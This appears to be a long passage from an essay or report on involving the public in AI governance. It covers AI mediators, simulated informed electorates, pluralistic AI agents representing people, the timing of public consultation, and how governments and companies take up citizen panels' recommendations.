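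Both experiments suggest that organisers should publish recordings of the people behind a statement along with the statement, though neither tested a mediator that drafts a group's conclusions. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. But moving recordings could make people accept an unfair decision, so organisers still need to check whether the draft represented the group, even if people feel the decision is legitimate.

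### Cheaper and more even-handed?

The strongest argument for AI mediators is their speed. The Habermas Machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and no human could combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. Public consultation helped produce a new US formula for allocating donated kidneys, but the process took 20 years, according to the 2026 paper. Faster drafting would shorten only part of such a process. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI agents that speak for individuals, notes that participants in a mediated discussion still have to read, write and come back as it develops.

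The claim of even-handedness has some support, since outside readers detected less of the writer's own opinion in the machine's statements than in those by amateurs. But a biased model could slant a hundred panels in the same direction, rather than the one panel a biased human drafter affects, and comparing the panels wouldn't reveal the problem. A model is easier to test than a person, though. Organisers can give it the same opinions with the majority and minority swapped, and see whether it treats the new minority the same way as the old one.

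If participants are discussing a company's own chatbot, an independent organiser should choose the mediating model and publish its prompt. A second model from another developer could draft a rival statement from the same opinions, and participants could vote on both.

Fish and colleagues propose a stronger check called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's. Organisers would adopt the model's set only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no large enough group that the set had neglected. If 20 of the 100 participants preferred one member's blunt "no alarm" to every statement the model had assigned them, the organisers would have to run the process again or choose a set from the statements people had voted on.

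## Simulated informed publics and AI representatives

A *simulated electorate* is a statistical or AI-based estimate of what a population would think if it were better informed. It is meant to predict informed answers from an ordinary survey, whereas a deliberative poll informs its participants. Participants have to do much less than they would with a language-model mediator, which can't draft anything until they have written down their opinions.

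### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

The statistical method compares people who know a lot about politics with people of similar backgrounds who know little:

1. A survey asks for people's opinion on a question, records traits such as age, income and religion, and tests their knowledge.
2. A statistical model estimates how opinion varies with knowledge and with those traits.
3. The researcher changes everyone's knowledge score to the highest possible value, leaves their other traits alone, and has the model predict their opinions again.
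4. The average of these predictions is the estimate of informed opinion.

For a yes-or-no question with one background trait, the model could be

chance of support = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bK + cD + dKD))

K is the knowledge score, from 0 to 1. D is the trait, coded, for example, as 1 for people over 40 and 0 for everyone else. The values of a, b, c and d are the ones that best fit the survey. The last term, called an interaction, lets knowledge affect one group's opinions more than the other's.

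Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should alert a reviewer when a user seems hopeless, and tests whether people know how often such alarms are wrong:

| Age group | Share of population | Share who pass the test | Support among those who pass | Support among those who fail | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and under | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Over 40 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 68% |

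The values a = 0, b = −0.85, c = 0.85 and d = 0.41 reproduce these figures. Actual support is 53 per cent, the average of 38 and 68. Setting K to 1 for everyone gives 30 per cent support in the younger group and 60 per cent in the older one, so simulated informed support is 45 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

The simulation keeps each group at its true share of the population. Counting only people who passed the test would give 37.5 per cent, which is too low because younger people make up three-quarters of those who passed but only half the population.

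### How far opinion moves

In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Larry Bartels summarises his 1996 study of the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Voters' actual choices were about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and those they would have made by tossing a coin. Many of the differences between individuals' actual and fully informed choices cancelled out across the electorate, but the national result still differed from the simulated fully informed result by an average of three percentage points. Incumbents benefited most from voters' ignorance.

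Scott Althaus, another political scientist, applied the method to opinions about policy. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* uses the 1988 and 1992 US election surveys to show that polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally well informed. His 2003 book gives larger estimates than Bartels found for elections. In *The case for modelled democracy* (2022), the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the average shift in Althaus's book was 6.5 points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals. The correction changed what the public as a whole seemed to prefer on nearly half the questions about how government should work.

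A shift in opinion does not always change who wins. In the six elections Bartels studied, the same candidates would have won with fully informed voters. Ahlstrom-Vij expects outcomes to change more often where there are more parties, and cites simulations in which one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones would probably have turned out differently.

He also tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey from the following year with six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4 per cent of respondents to 54.5 per cent. It rose to 55.7 per cent when he left party identity and union membership out of the model, but only to 51.9 per cent when he kept them and added a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

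All three versions increase support for remaining, but the largest increase is two and a half times the smallest. If actual support had been 46 per cent, the largest increase would have produced a majority for remaining and the smallest would not. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models. Someone would still have to decide which models are reasonable, and in a close vote that decision could determine the winner.

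### What else informed people have in common

The method assumes that when informed and uninformed people with the same recorded traits disagree, the cause is knowledge. Ingham and Wiens's *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* shows how this reasoning can fail. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher average risk than people who don't, because people take them when they are already at risk. Likewise, people who move in affluent circles may learn more about politics and also pick up attitudes that affect their votes.

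Ingham and Wiens argue against *epistocracy*, a system that would give more political power to people who know more, for example by restricting the vote to those who pass a test. Their objection applies less to a simulation, because it counts everyone and compares people within the same social group, although it can adjust only for measured traits.

In the alarm example, suppose half of the younger people who passed the test belong to privacy groups. Only 10 per cent of them support alerts, and they would feel the same way without knowing the figures. Among the other half, support is 50 per cent, the same as among younger people who failed. Knowledge then makes no difference to younger people's views, but the model still predicts that informing all of them would cut their support from 38 to 30 per cent. Correcting that mistake puts overall informed support at 49 per cent, so half of the eight-point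 shift in overall support came from who the informed people were.

*Are there demographic objections to democracy*, a reply to Ingham and Wiens, argues that the same reasoning also produces objections to democracy. That may be a fair defence in a dispute about who should vote, but it can't show that knowledge caused a simulated shift in opinion. An experiment can show that knowledge changes opinions. In 2001, the political scientist Martin Gilens reported on surveys that gave relevant facts to randomly chosen people. Because the selection was random, hidden differences between informed and uninformed people could not explain the changes in opinion that followed.

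### Who decides what counts as informed

The surveys that Althaus used test general political knowledge, such as who the Speaker of the House is or which party controls Congress. Ahlstrom-Vij defends such tests by arguing that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. Scores on as few as five questions also match interviewers' independent impressions of how well informed people are. So the exact choice of questions should matter little.

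This defence works well for general elections but is weaker for a narrow subject. Gilens found that knowing specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the budget goes to foreign aid, affects people's judgements in ways that general knowledge tests don't measure. Somebody who can name several foreign leaders may know nothing about how often a chatbot's alarm is wrong. A developer would need a test about the alarm, and the people who wrote it would have the same power as those who write a briefing. They could count people as informed for knowing that the alarm reaches 8 of the 10 users in danger, or for knowing that 50 of its 58 alerts are false.

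People with high scores can also hold strong misconceptions. Bartels describes a 1996 survey in which a majority of Republicans said the federal deficit had grown under President Clinton, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. He notes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are generally well informed, because following politics closely also teaches them what their own side would like to be true. Raising everyone to the top score could spread some of those mistakes across the simulated public.

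Another objection is that a test of facts doesn't measure what people learn from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model leaves people's income, race and other traits unchanged, so it preserves the experience that usually goes with them. This works only when the traits predict the experience. A model with data on a woman's age, income and party has no record of the time a false alarm brought the police to her door.

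### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers can use a language model to simulate public opinion without running a new survey. They describe a person to the model, for example a 52-year-old nurse with two children, and ask it to answer as that person would. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces an artificial opinion poll within hours.

Such predictions are somewhat informative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models predicted people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did. Political orientation is a fairly weak baseline, since two people on the left may disagree about nuclear power. In Fish and colleagues' abortion trial, GPT-4o's predictions were off by nearly a point on a scale from 0 to 6.

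Uniformity may be a bigger problem than inaccuracy about individuals. According to research that Anthis and colleagues review, leading models reflect a fairly narrow set of human values, and models assigned opposing political positions drift towards the model's own political biases as they debate. A 2025 study also found that groups of interacting models can develop biases that none of them shows alone. A thousand answers from one model are therefore much less informative than answers from a thousand people. Surveying more people reduces random error, but asking a model more times won't correct a systematic error, such as understating opposition to the alarm by 10 points.

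Anthis and colleagues tried to get more variety by giving each simulated person, or *persona*, a written life story as well as a list of traits. They created 368 personas, matched to the US population on traits such as age, gender and occupation, and had AI agents represent them in 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because everyone already agreed. Of the 1,000 resulting policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but also in the policy of a group they were not in 69 per cent of the time.

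Real people might also have agreed that humans should approve important actions, and without a human comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from the models. The researchers used their personas to test a procedure before trying it on humans, not to predict what people think.

### Agents that argue on someone's behalf

In this procedure, AI agents each represent a person in a policy discussion. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call them *pluralistic agents*. Each agent first interviews the person it represents. The agents then discuss the policy under aliases, each sending one message per round, and a separate AI system drafts the policy and revises it in response to their arguments. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, requires participants to return and criticise its drafts.

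Anthis and colleagues see three uses for AI agents that represent people. People could contribute to many more decisions than they have time for. They could have a say on subjects that would take long training to follow. And agents could discuss information that a company won't show the public, such as the phrases that trigger alerts in a chatbot. In that case, though, people couldn't read the full discussion to check whether their agents had represented them well.

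Because the agents had agreed so easily on written rules, the researchers gave them a task with built-in conflict. Groups of five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. The researchers measured each persona's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the persona wanted:

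similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |persona's share − group's share|

If a persona wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and its group splits it equally, the two splits differ by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. These differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, personas had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them accurately. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Whether agents argued from logic or from personal stories made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least.

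The researchers repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models and reported how large the effects were:

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 points |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | about 1.75 points |

These gains look small, but how someone instructs their agent could matter as much as whether they have one. The benefit of having an agent was 6.2 points, since a persona's preferred budget had a similarity of 75.0 with its own group's budget and 68.8 with the budgets of groups it took no part in. If the effects of length and cooperation add together, an agent told to write 100 words and cooperate as little as possible would gain about 6.5 points over one told to write 5 words and cooperate fully.

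Some of this advantage may be fair, since a person who cares deeply about privacy has a reason to want a stubborn agent. But it also goes to anyone who has learned to write the instructions well, including lobbyists, and to anyone who can afford a more persuasive model. Organisers could give every agent the same model and word limit and rotate the speaking order. Stubbornness would be harder to control, because making all agents equally willing to compromise would also restrict people with good reasons to hold firm.

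### What 746 people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans through an online survey company, and 746 of them passed an attention check. Each person tried three procedures in random order, each time on an AI policy topic chosen at random:

- **Direct discussion.** The person argued about the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Pluralistic agents.** An agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the discussion.
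- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the person, read four interviews with invented people and wrote the budget alone.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The figure for satisfaction depends heavily on which measure they use. In this table, the effects are in standard deviations, and the last two percentages are calculated from the rounded effects:

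| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction when comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction during each procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |

The result for fairness is the most encouraging, because the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant. But no participant discussed anything with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. The researchers did ask people to imagine choosing between agents and a discussion with other humans, and the answers split evenly. Some participants had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion, which may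 have made being represented by an agent more attractive.

Participants generally thought that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, although the agents had only a short survey and three interview replies to work from. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked the procedure more relative to speaking for themselves. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

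Taking part directly also changed people's minds slightly more. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after their agents spoke for them. The difference points to a basic limit of the method. An agent argues for what its person thought during the interview, so if another agent makes a good point about false alarms, the absent person can't reconsider before the group decides.

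### Predicted consent and actual consent

Even a perfect prediction might lack the authority of a real decision, but Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this needn't be an obstacle. In his proposal, everyone would still take part in elections, but a model's estimate of their informed preferences would decide the outcome. He sees voting as a way to make government serve people's preferences, and for this purpose he counts their informed preferences as their real ones. If a definition of democracy requires that votes themselves decide the outcome, he concludes, "so much the worse for 'democracy,' so understood". He presents the proposal as worth investigating, not as something governments should adopt now.

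His argument works only if consent matters solely because it reveals what people want. Medical practice suggests that consent matters for other reasons too. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient according to a good guess about what the patient would choose. But if the patient is awake, even an accurate guess doesn't entitle the doctor to operate, because the patient can be asked and may refuse. A prediction is a reasonable substitute when asking is impossible, but developers can usually ask the public.

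People can also reject the question, as members of the French climate convention did with the carbon tax. A simulated convention would have produced a percentage in favour of the tax, because the survey behind it would have offered no way to reject the question.

Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that a political arrangement is legitimate only if nobody can reasonably object to it, and he believes his proposal can meet that standard. But someone who loses a simulated vote has a serious complaint. A person who supported the alarm would learn that most people had voted with her, and that she had lost because a model predicted many of them would have changed their minds if they had known more. To challenge that prediction, she would have to dispute the choice of test questions and control variables, which few people are equipped to do.

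Pluralistic agents have a better claim to authority than a regression, provided that people choose to appoint them, because appointing a representative is an act of consent, like hiring a lawyer. But a lawyer's client can normally read a proposed settlement and reject it, and an agent's decision should count only if the person it represents has the same right. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. A developer could have agents review hundreds of minor rules for a chatbot and pick out the few on which the people they represent seem to disagree most. Those people, or a panel drawn from them by lot, could then hear the evidence and vote.

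## When in an AI system's development the public is asked

Even a panel that hears the evidence and votes can only change what the developer hasn't yet settled. By the time members consider an alarm for users who feel hopeless, the developer may already have built it, hired the reviewers and told customers about it. Asking the panel earlier would leave more choices open, but members would have less to examine.

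### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, changing it is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the knowledge comes late because an early technology can still take many forms, and its effects appear only as people turn it into products, use it widely and build other things around it.

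*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the British think tank Demos, gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison's early projects in New York put small generators in individual homes and offices, but he lost a fight for investment to Nikola Tesla, and a central grid became the standard. Returning to small local generators would now mean changing planning, land use and building design as well as the machines.

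Wilsdon and Willis argue that public discussion should move "upstream", to a stage when it can still affect what researchers work on. British scientists had first tried to educate the public and then consult it, but the consultations were mostly about whether a technology was safe. People also wanted to know who needed it, who would control it and who would benefit, but investors and researchers had usually settled those questions by then.

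Experts have sometimes tried to anticipate a technology's effects without consulting the public. In 1973 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Its eleven members, all men working in the field, called for a voluntary pause in some experiments. The committee was cautious about risk, but nobody had asked the public what the research should be for.

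### GM Nation?

Britain's national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops is the standard example of asking the public too late. GM tomato paste had reached British shops in the mid-1990s, though retailers later withdrew it, and the government had begun farm trials in 1998. The debate, called GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the debate and was written by its official evaluators. An estimated 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, and organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Ten closed groups, with 77 members in all, met twice, two weeks apart, to show how people who hadn't volunteered for the debate would respond.

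Just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The closed groups preferred a delay to a permanent ban. Over their two weeks, they became more convinced of possible medical benefits but more worried about risks. A survey straight after the debate, reported in Ipsos' *GM Food*, found 36 per cent of the public against GM food, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent neither. So the open meetings had made the country look more hostile to GM than it was.

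Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues report that the government had promised to take lay views into account alongside expert advice. But Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had little influence, and they found no clear trace of its results in later policy.

Wilsdon and Willis think the timing was probably the biggest flaw, because the debate came too late to redirect GM research or alter the companies' commitments. They are right about the research, but the debate was early enough to inform the decision it was meant for, because the government had not yet decided whether to allow GM crops to be grown commercially in Britain. Ministers never explained how they would use the results, and the main debate lasted only six weeks. Critics also found it unhelpful that the government reviewed the science and the economics separately, in parallel with the debate. An earlier debate with these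 other faults might have had no more effect.

### The nanotechnology panels

Britain had a chance to ask the public sooner about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2004 a joint inquiry by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering argued that the field was still upstream, in that many investment decisions had yet to be made, the most radical effects were hypothetical, and few people had heard of it.

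NanoJury UK, the country's first citizens' jury on nanotechnology, met in West Yorkshire in 2005. The jurors chose one of its two topics, young people and exclusion, and the funders and organisers chose the other, nanotechnology, as *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* explains.

Four jurors presented recommendations in London that September. The *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005) lists health technologies without discrimination, technology that brings jobs, effective communication, and proper regulation of nanoparticles. The first three would suit almost any new technology, but the fourth concerned particles already causing health worries, so jurors had something definite to discuss.

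The evaluator, Nick Pidgeon, praised the jury's representative membership, its oversight panel and its direct link to government, according to *Nanojury UK*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Doug Parr of Greenpeace, one of the sponsors, thought the recommendations didn't reflect the richness of the discussions. Pidgeon had served on the 2004 inquiry's working group, so he had some connection to the campaign for early engagement. In a later article, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon call the jury a successful first step and its recommendations balanced. They also say that businesses need not fear that the public will talk only about dangers.

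The government also funded four "Nanodialogues" that year to test whether upstream engagement was useful. One was about how the research councils, which distribute public money for science, could anticipate public concerns when setting priorities (the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* describes another). This was closer to Wilsdon and Willis's idea than a jury on nanotechnology in general, because the research councils were about to make a specific kind of choice. Even so, Demos sounded much less certain about public engagement in its next report, as *Uncertainties about public engagement* observes.

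### What an early panel has to go on

*Moving engagement “upstream”?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007), which draws on interviews with 24 people involved in the nanotechnology debate, supports asking the public early but raises concerns. An early panel has few products or examples to examine. Its members know little beforehand, so they depend more on the information organisers give them, which may stress only a few points of view. Their answers also depend more on how they are asked. In the 2004 inquiry, a survey found fairly positive views among people who had heard of nanotechnology, but workshops that discussed it at length found mixed views.

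The alarm shows how a forecast can decide the outcome. Before anyone has built it, engineers might predict that the sensitive setting will catch 9 of the 10 people in danger and intrude needlessly on 20 others. In use it catches 8 and intrudes on 50. The strict setting performs as predicted, catching 5 and intruding on 10. For a panel that accepts 10 needless intrusions to reach one more person, the scores are:

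| Setting | Score on the forecast | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 × 10 − 10 = 40 | 5 × 10 − 10 = 40 |
| Sensitive | 9 × 10 − 20 = 70 | 8 × 10 − 50 = 30 |

The same people, with the same values, would choose the sensitive setting if asked early and the strict one if asked late. The difference would come from the engineers' optimism, even though nobody misled the public on purpose.

This is a good reason not to ask an early panel to pick a setting, but a much weaker reason not to ask it whether a company should offer a chatbot as a confidant to lonely people, or whether strangers may ever read what users tell the chatbot. Those answers also depend on forecasts, but less on exact figures. *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics* similarly argues that upstream engagement needs new questions, not just the old procedures used earlier.

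### Five points of entry

The public could enter an AI system's development at five points. The table uses the consultations by AI developers and Danish organisers described earlier.

| Point of entry | What people could decide about the hopeless user | Where organisers have asked the public | What was already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Whether a chatbot should act as a confidant at all | Democracy X's 2026 labs come closest, with questions about hopes and fears for a Danish public-service assistant | The proposal for an assistant |
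| Training data | Whether a model may learn from private conversations about distress | None of the developers' consultations put this to participants as a decision about a model in training | The data behind the models that participants later discussed |
| Model specification | When the chatbot should suggest help, and when it should just listen | Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 | The training method and most product features |
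| Testing before release | Which failures to look for, and how many to tolerate | OpenAI's pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project asked which risks to measure. CoVal's participants supplied criteria for grading answers | The decision to develop the models, and the standard for releasing them |
| Revision after use | Whether to keep, change or remove the alarm | Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, and OpenAI's 2025 changes to its Model Spec | Products on the market, and plans for selling them |

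Developers have mostly asked the public about the specification and about products people already use. Answers are easiest to act on at these stages, since staff can rewrite a paragraph far more easily than they can abandon a model. But the choice of stage also limits which answers developers can use. Anthropic's researchers dropped a proposal that an AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution couldn't make that happen. The proposal would have been relevant if participants had been discussing the product's design.

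Asking the public early doesn't help if the people who control the budget make their decisions separately. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note a common criticism of public engagement in science, that the key commitments are made elsewhere, and often even earlier. Kris Rose, formerly of Meta, made much the same complaint about early public consultations on AI.

AI developers have one advantage over the sellers of GM seed because they replace their models often. Evidence that comes too late for one model can still shape the next. A panel deciding whether to include an alarm in the successor would learn far more from a year of conversation logs than from any forecast. But the company's investments and its users' habits also carry over, and a feature that millions of people rely on is hard to remove from any version.

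### Panels that take months, models that lead for weeks

That turnover also makes speed a problem. In a 2026 count, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the leading AI model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The last column below divides the length of each process by seven weeks.

| Process | Approximate length | Typical spells at the top |
|---|---|---|
| One policy in the 2023 Collective Dialogues project | 2 weeks | 0.3 |
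| Danish consensus conference, from the panel's side | 3 months | 2 |
| French climate convention | 9 months | 6 |
| GM Nation?, from the minister's go-ahead to the last day | 51 weeks | 7 |

A panel that began by studying the best model available could thus finish with advice on one that several others had surpassed. This is less of a problem than it seems, because people keep using a model after it loses first place, and the rival that overtook it may belong to another company. A specification can also govern several models in turn. It matters more whether the facts the panel relied on still hold when its advice arrives.

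Participants in a consensus conference spend much of their time learning the subject, questioning witnesses and finding out what they disagree about. Organisers could move faster, as the Collective Dialogues team did, but cutting this time would make the public's answer less informed.

*Principles that outlast a model* don't have to be put to the public again each time a new model is developed. A panel that has accepted 10 needless intrusions to reach one more person has in effect judged every later alarm of the same kind, and staff can apply the figure to a new model in an afternoon. The figure stops being useful when the kind of alarm changes. If the next model can telephone a user's family by itself, an intrusion could be a call to relatives instead of a stranger reading a message, and the panel hasn't agreed to ten of those calls. A limit such as "never contact relatives without permission"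 would last longer, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

A *standing panel* could deal with changes that the old principles don't cover. Its members would already understand the alarm and could meet within a week or two. NanoJury's members made a related recommendation, that further juries be held as the technology developed. But people who meet the same engineers every month may start to think like them. If eight of the panel's 24 members were replaced every four months, each person would serve for a year, and at least 16 would always have four months' experience. Newcomers could ask why the others had stopped objecting to something.

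*Scheduled revisions* fit Collingridge's advice best. Genus and Stirling note that writers on responsible innovation often adopt one of his remedies, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, but undervalue others, such as keeping several options open. A developer could do both by making the alarm a separate part that staff can switch off without retraining the model, and by avoiding long contracts for reviewers. It could also keep offering some randomly chosen users a version without the alarm, so that the panel has a comparison when it meets again. These steps cost money, and if the alarm works, withholding it will harm people. A panel should therefore approve such a trial before it starts.

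A yearly review alone would be too slow, since about seven models may have taken the lead in that time. The developer should also have to recall the panel when a fact behind its decision changes by more than an agreed amount. If members accepted the sensitive setting expecting it to intrude on 50 of every 1,000 people who say they feel hopeless, they could ask to meet again if the figure passed 60. An outside statistician would need to do the counting, because a developer that wants to keep the alarm has a reason to find no important change.

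## What happens to a panel's conclusions

A developer that recalls its panel when the facts change still has to decide what to do with the new answer. *Uptake*, meaning what a decision-maker does with a panel's conclusions, comes in degrees. Suppose a panel accepts the strict alarm for users who feel hopeless, on condition that reviewers never send the police without asking the user. The company could respond in five ways:

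| Degree of uptake | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Ignored | Says and does nothing |
| Noted | Thanks the members and says that their views will inform its work |
| Answered in writing | States by a fixed date what it will do about each recommendation, and why |
| Adopted in part | Installs the alarm but lets reviewers send the police |
| Binding | Installs the alarm with the condition, because it agreed beforehand to follow the vote |

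Partial adoption can be worse for the panel than a refusal. Here, by adopting the alarm without the condition, the company could truthfully say it had adopted one of two recommendations, even though members might have voted against the alarm on those terms.

### What governments have done

*Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes eight ways mini-publics have influenced politics, including making policy directly, informing public debate, testing whether people would accept a plan, and giving officials a way out of a dispute. Goodin and Dryzek deliberately picked successes, so their examples show that mini-publics can have these effects but not how often they do.

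In Denmark, people expected Parliament and the political parties to respond explicitly to consensus conferences, though no law required it. Parliament refused to fund animal gene technology in a research programme after the 1987 conference, and banned the irradiation of food, except for dry spices, after another in 1989. The timing suggests the panels had some influence, but as Goodin and Dryzek concede, a sceptic could say the government would have chosen the same policies anyway.

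The Canadian province of British Columbia went further in 2004. Its legislature had set up an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens to recommend a voting system, and the government had promised to hold a referendum on any change they proposed. The assembly held 50 public hearings, received 1,600 written submissions and proposed a new system. The government kept its promise and held the referendum the next year. About 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent required for it to pass.

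At the other extreme, before a citizens' jury on container deposits had reported, the premier of New South Wales in Australia allegedly promised the drinks industry that he would introduce no legislation, whatever the jury recommended.

Officials may welcome a panel's answer when they are stuck. In 1999 the health authority in Leicester, England, proposed moving heart and breast care units out of Glenfield hospital, and 150,000 people signed a petition against it. A citizens' jury met for four days and agreed with the authority that one hospital should specialise in planned care, but chose a different hospital. The authority accepted the jury's conclusion, and one of its administrators later described the jury as a way out of a messy situation.

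Influence can also fade. At large public meetings on rebuilding Lower Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, participants rejected all six official plans, mostly because the plans contained too much office and commercial space. The planners dropped them within weeks, but moved back towards commercial priorities in later years. A panel on the alarm would therefore need to check a year later whether the company was still keeping to the condition about the police.

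### Which proposals survive

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) measured uptake more systematically in *Cherry-picking participation*. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each of 39 public participation processes that Spanish local authorities ran between 2007 and 2011, and used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to the proposals. They didn't count an official's promise to act as implementation.

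Authorities had fully implemented 36 per cent of the proposals. They had rejected or abandoned about half of the rest, and had changed or only partly carried out the other half. They had fully implemented all the proposals from four of the 39 processes, some from 32, and none from three.

The researchers then estimated how each feature of a proposal affected its chances, holding the others constant:

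| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both governing politicians and officials | 46% | 17% |
| Outside funding | 49% | 31% |
| High cost (compared with low cost) | 24% | 49% |
| Challenge to existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| Origin in a participatory budget, which divides up a sum of public money | 51% | 30% |

Proposals had a 45 per cent chance of being implemented in full if the process had facilitators, good information and outside consultants, compared with 24 per cent if it had none of these. The town's size, income and experience of public participation made no significant difference.

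This is good evidence that authorities choose the proposals they find easiest or already like. The figure for internal support needs some caution, because the researchers collected their information three to seven years later, when officials may have remembered supporting whatever they had carried out. Most of these processes were budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, where people usually volunteer or represent an organisation, but political support was also strongly linked to uptake in 62 European mini-publics held between 2000 and 2021.

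A high adoption rate for a panel's recommendations can be misleading. If a company adopted nine easy recommendations about the wording of crisis messages and refused the one that would end hours-long conversations with distressed users, it could report that it had adopted 90 per cent of them. A better report would list separately the recommendations the company had opposed before the panel met.

### A promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

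President Macron promised the French climate convention only that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". This sounded close to binding, but he could not promise that parliament would approve them.

The convention adopted 149 proposals. In June 2020 Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, a 4 per cent tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

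The citizens met again in February 2021, before parliament had passed the law, to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account.

The shorter limit on flights shows why the two sides could disagree so sharply about whether proposals were adopted. A minister can count this one as adopted because France now restricts such flights, while a citizen can count it as rejected because most of the routes the convention wanted to close are still open. Whoever commissions a panel should therefore say, before it meets, who will judge whether a modified proposal still does what the members intended.

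### Two recent panels on AI

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries for three sessions over three months. AI was one of many topics, along with social media, political transparency and preparing for crises. The Brussels Times reports that the panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, grouped under public participation, accountability, reliable information and social cohesion.

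The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on a programme it had presented in November 2025. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said they "reinforce our commitment" to safer online spaces. On the scale above, this response counts as noting the recommendations. If the recommendations mostly support what the Commission was already planning, it will be hard to tell later whether the panel changed anything.

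In September 2025 Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission's research partner, a charity called the Health Foundation, then held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. In June 2026 the commission's chair said that the whole programme of research and public engagement would "directly influence" its recommendations (MHRA, 2026).

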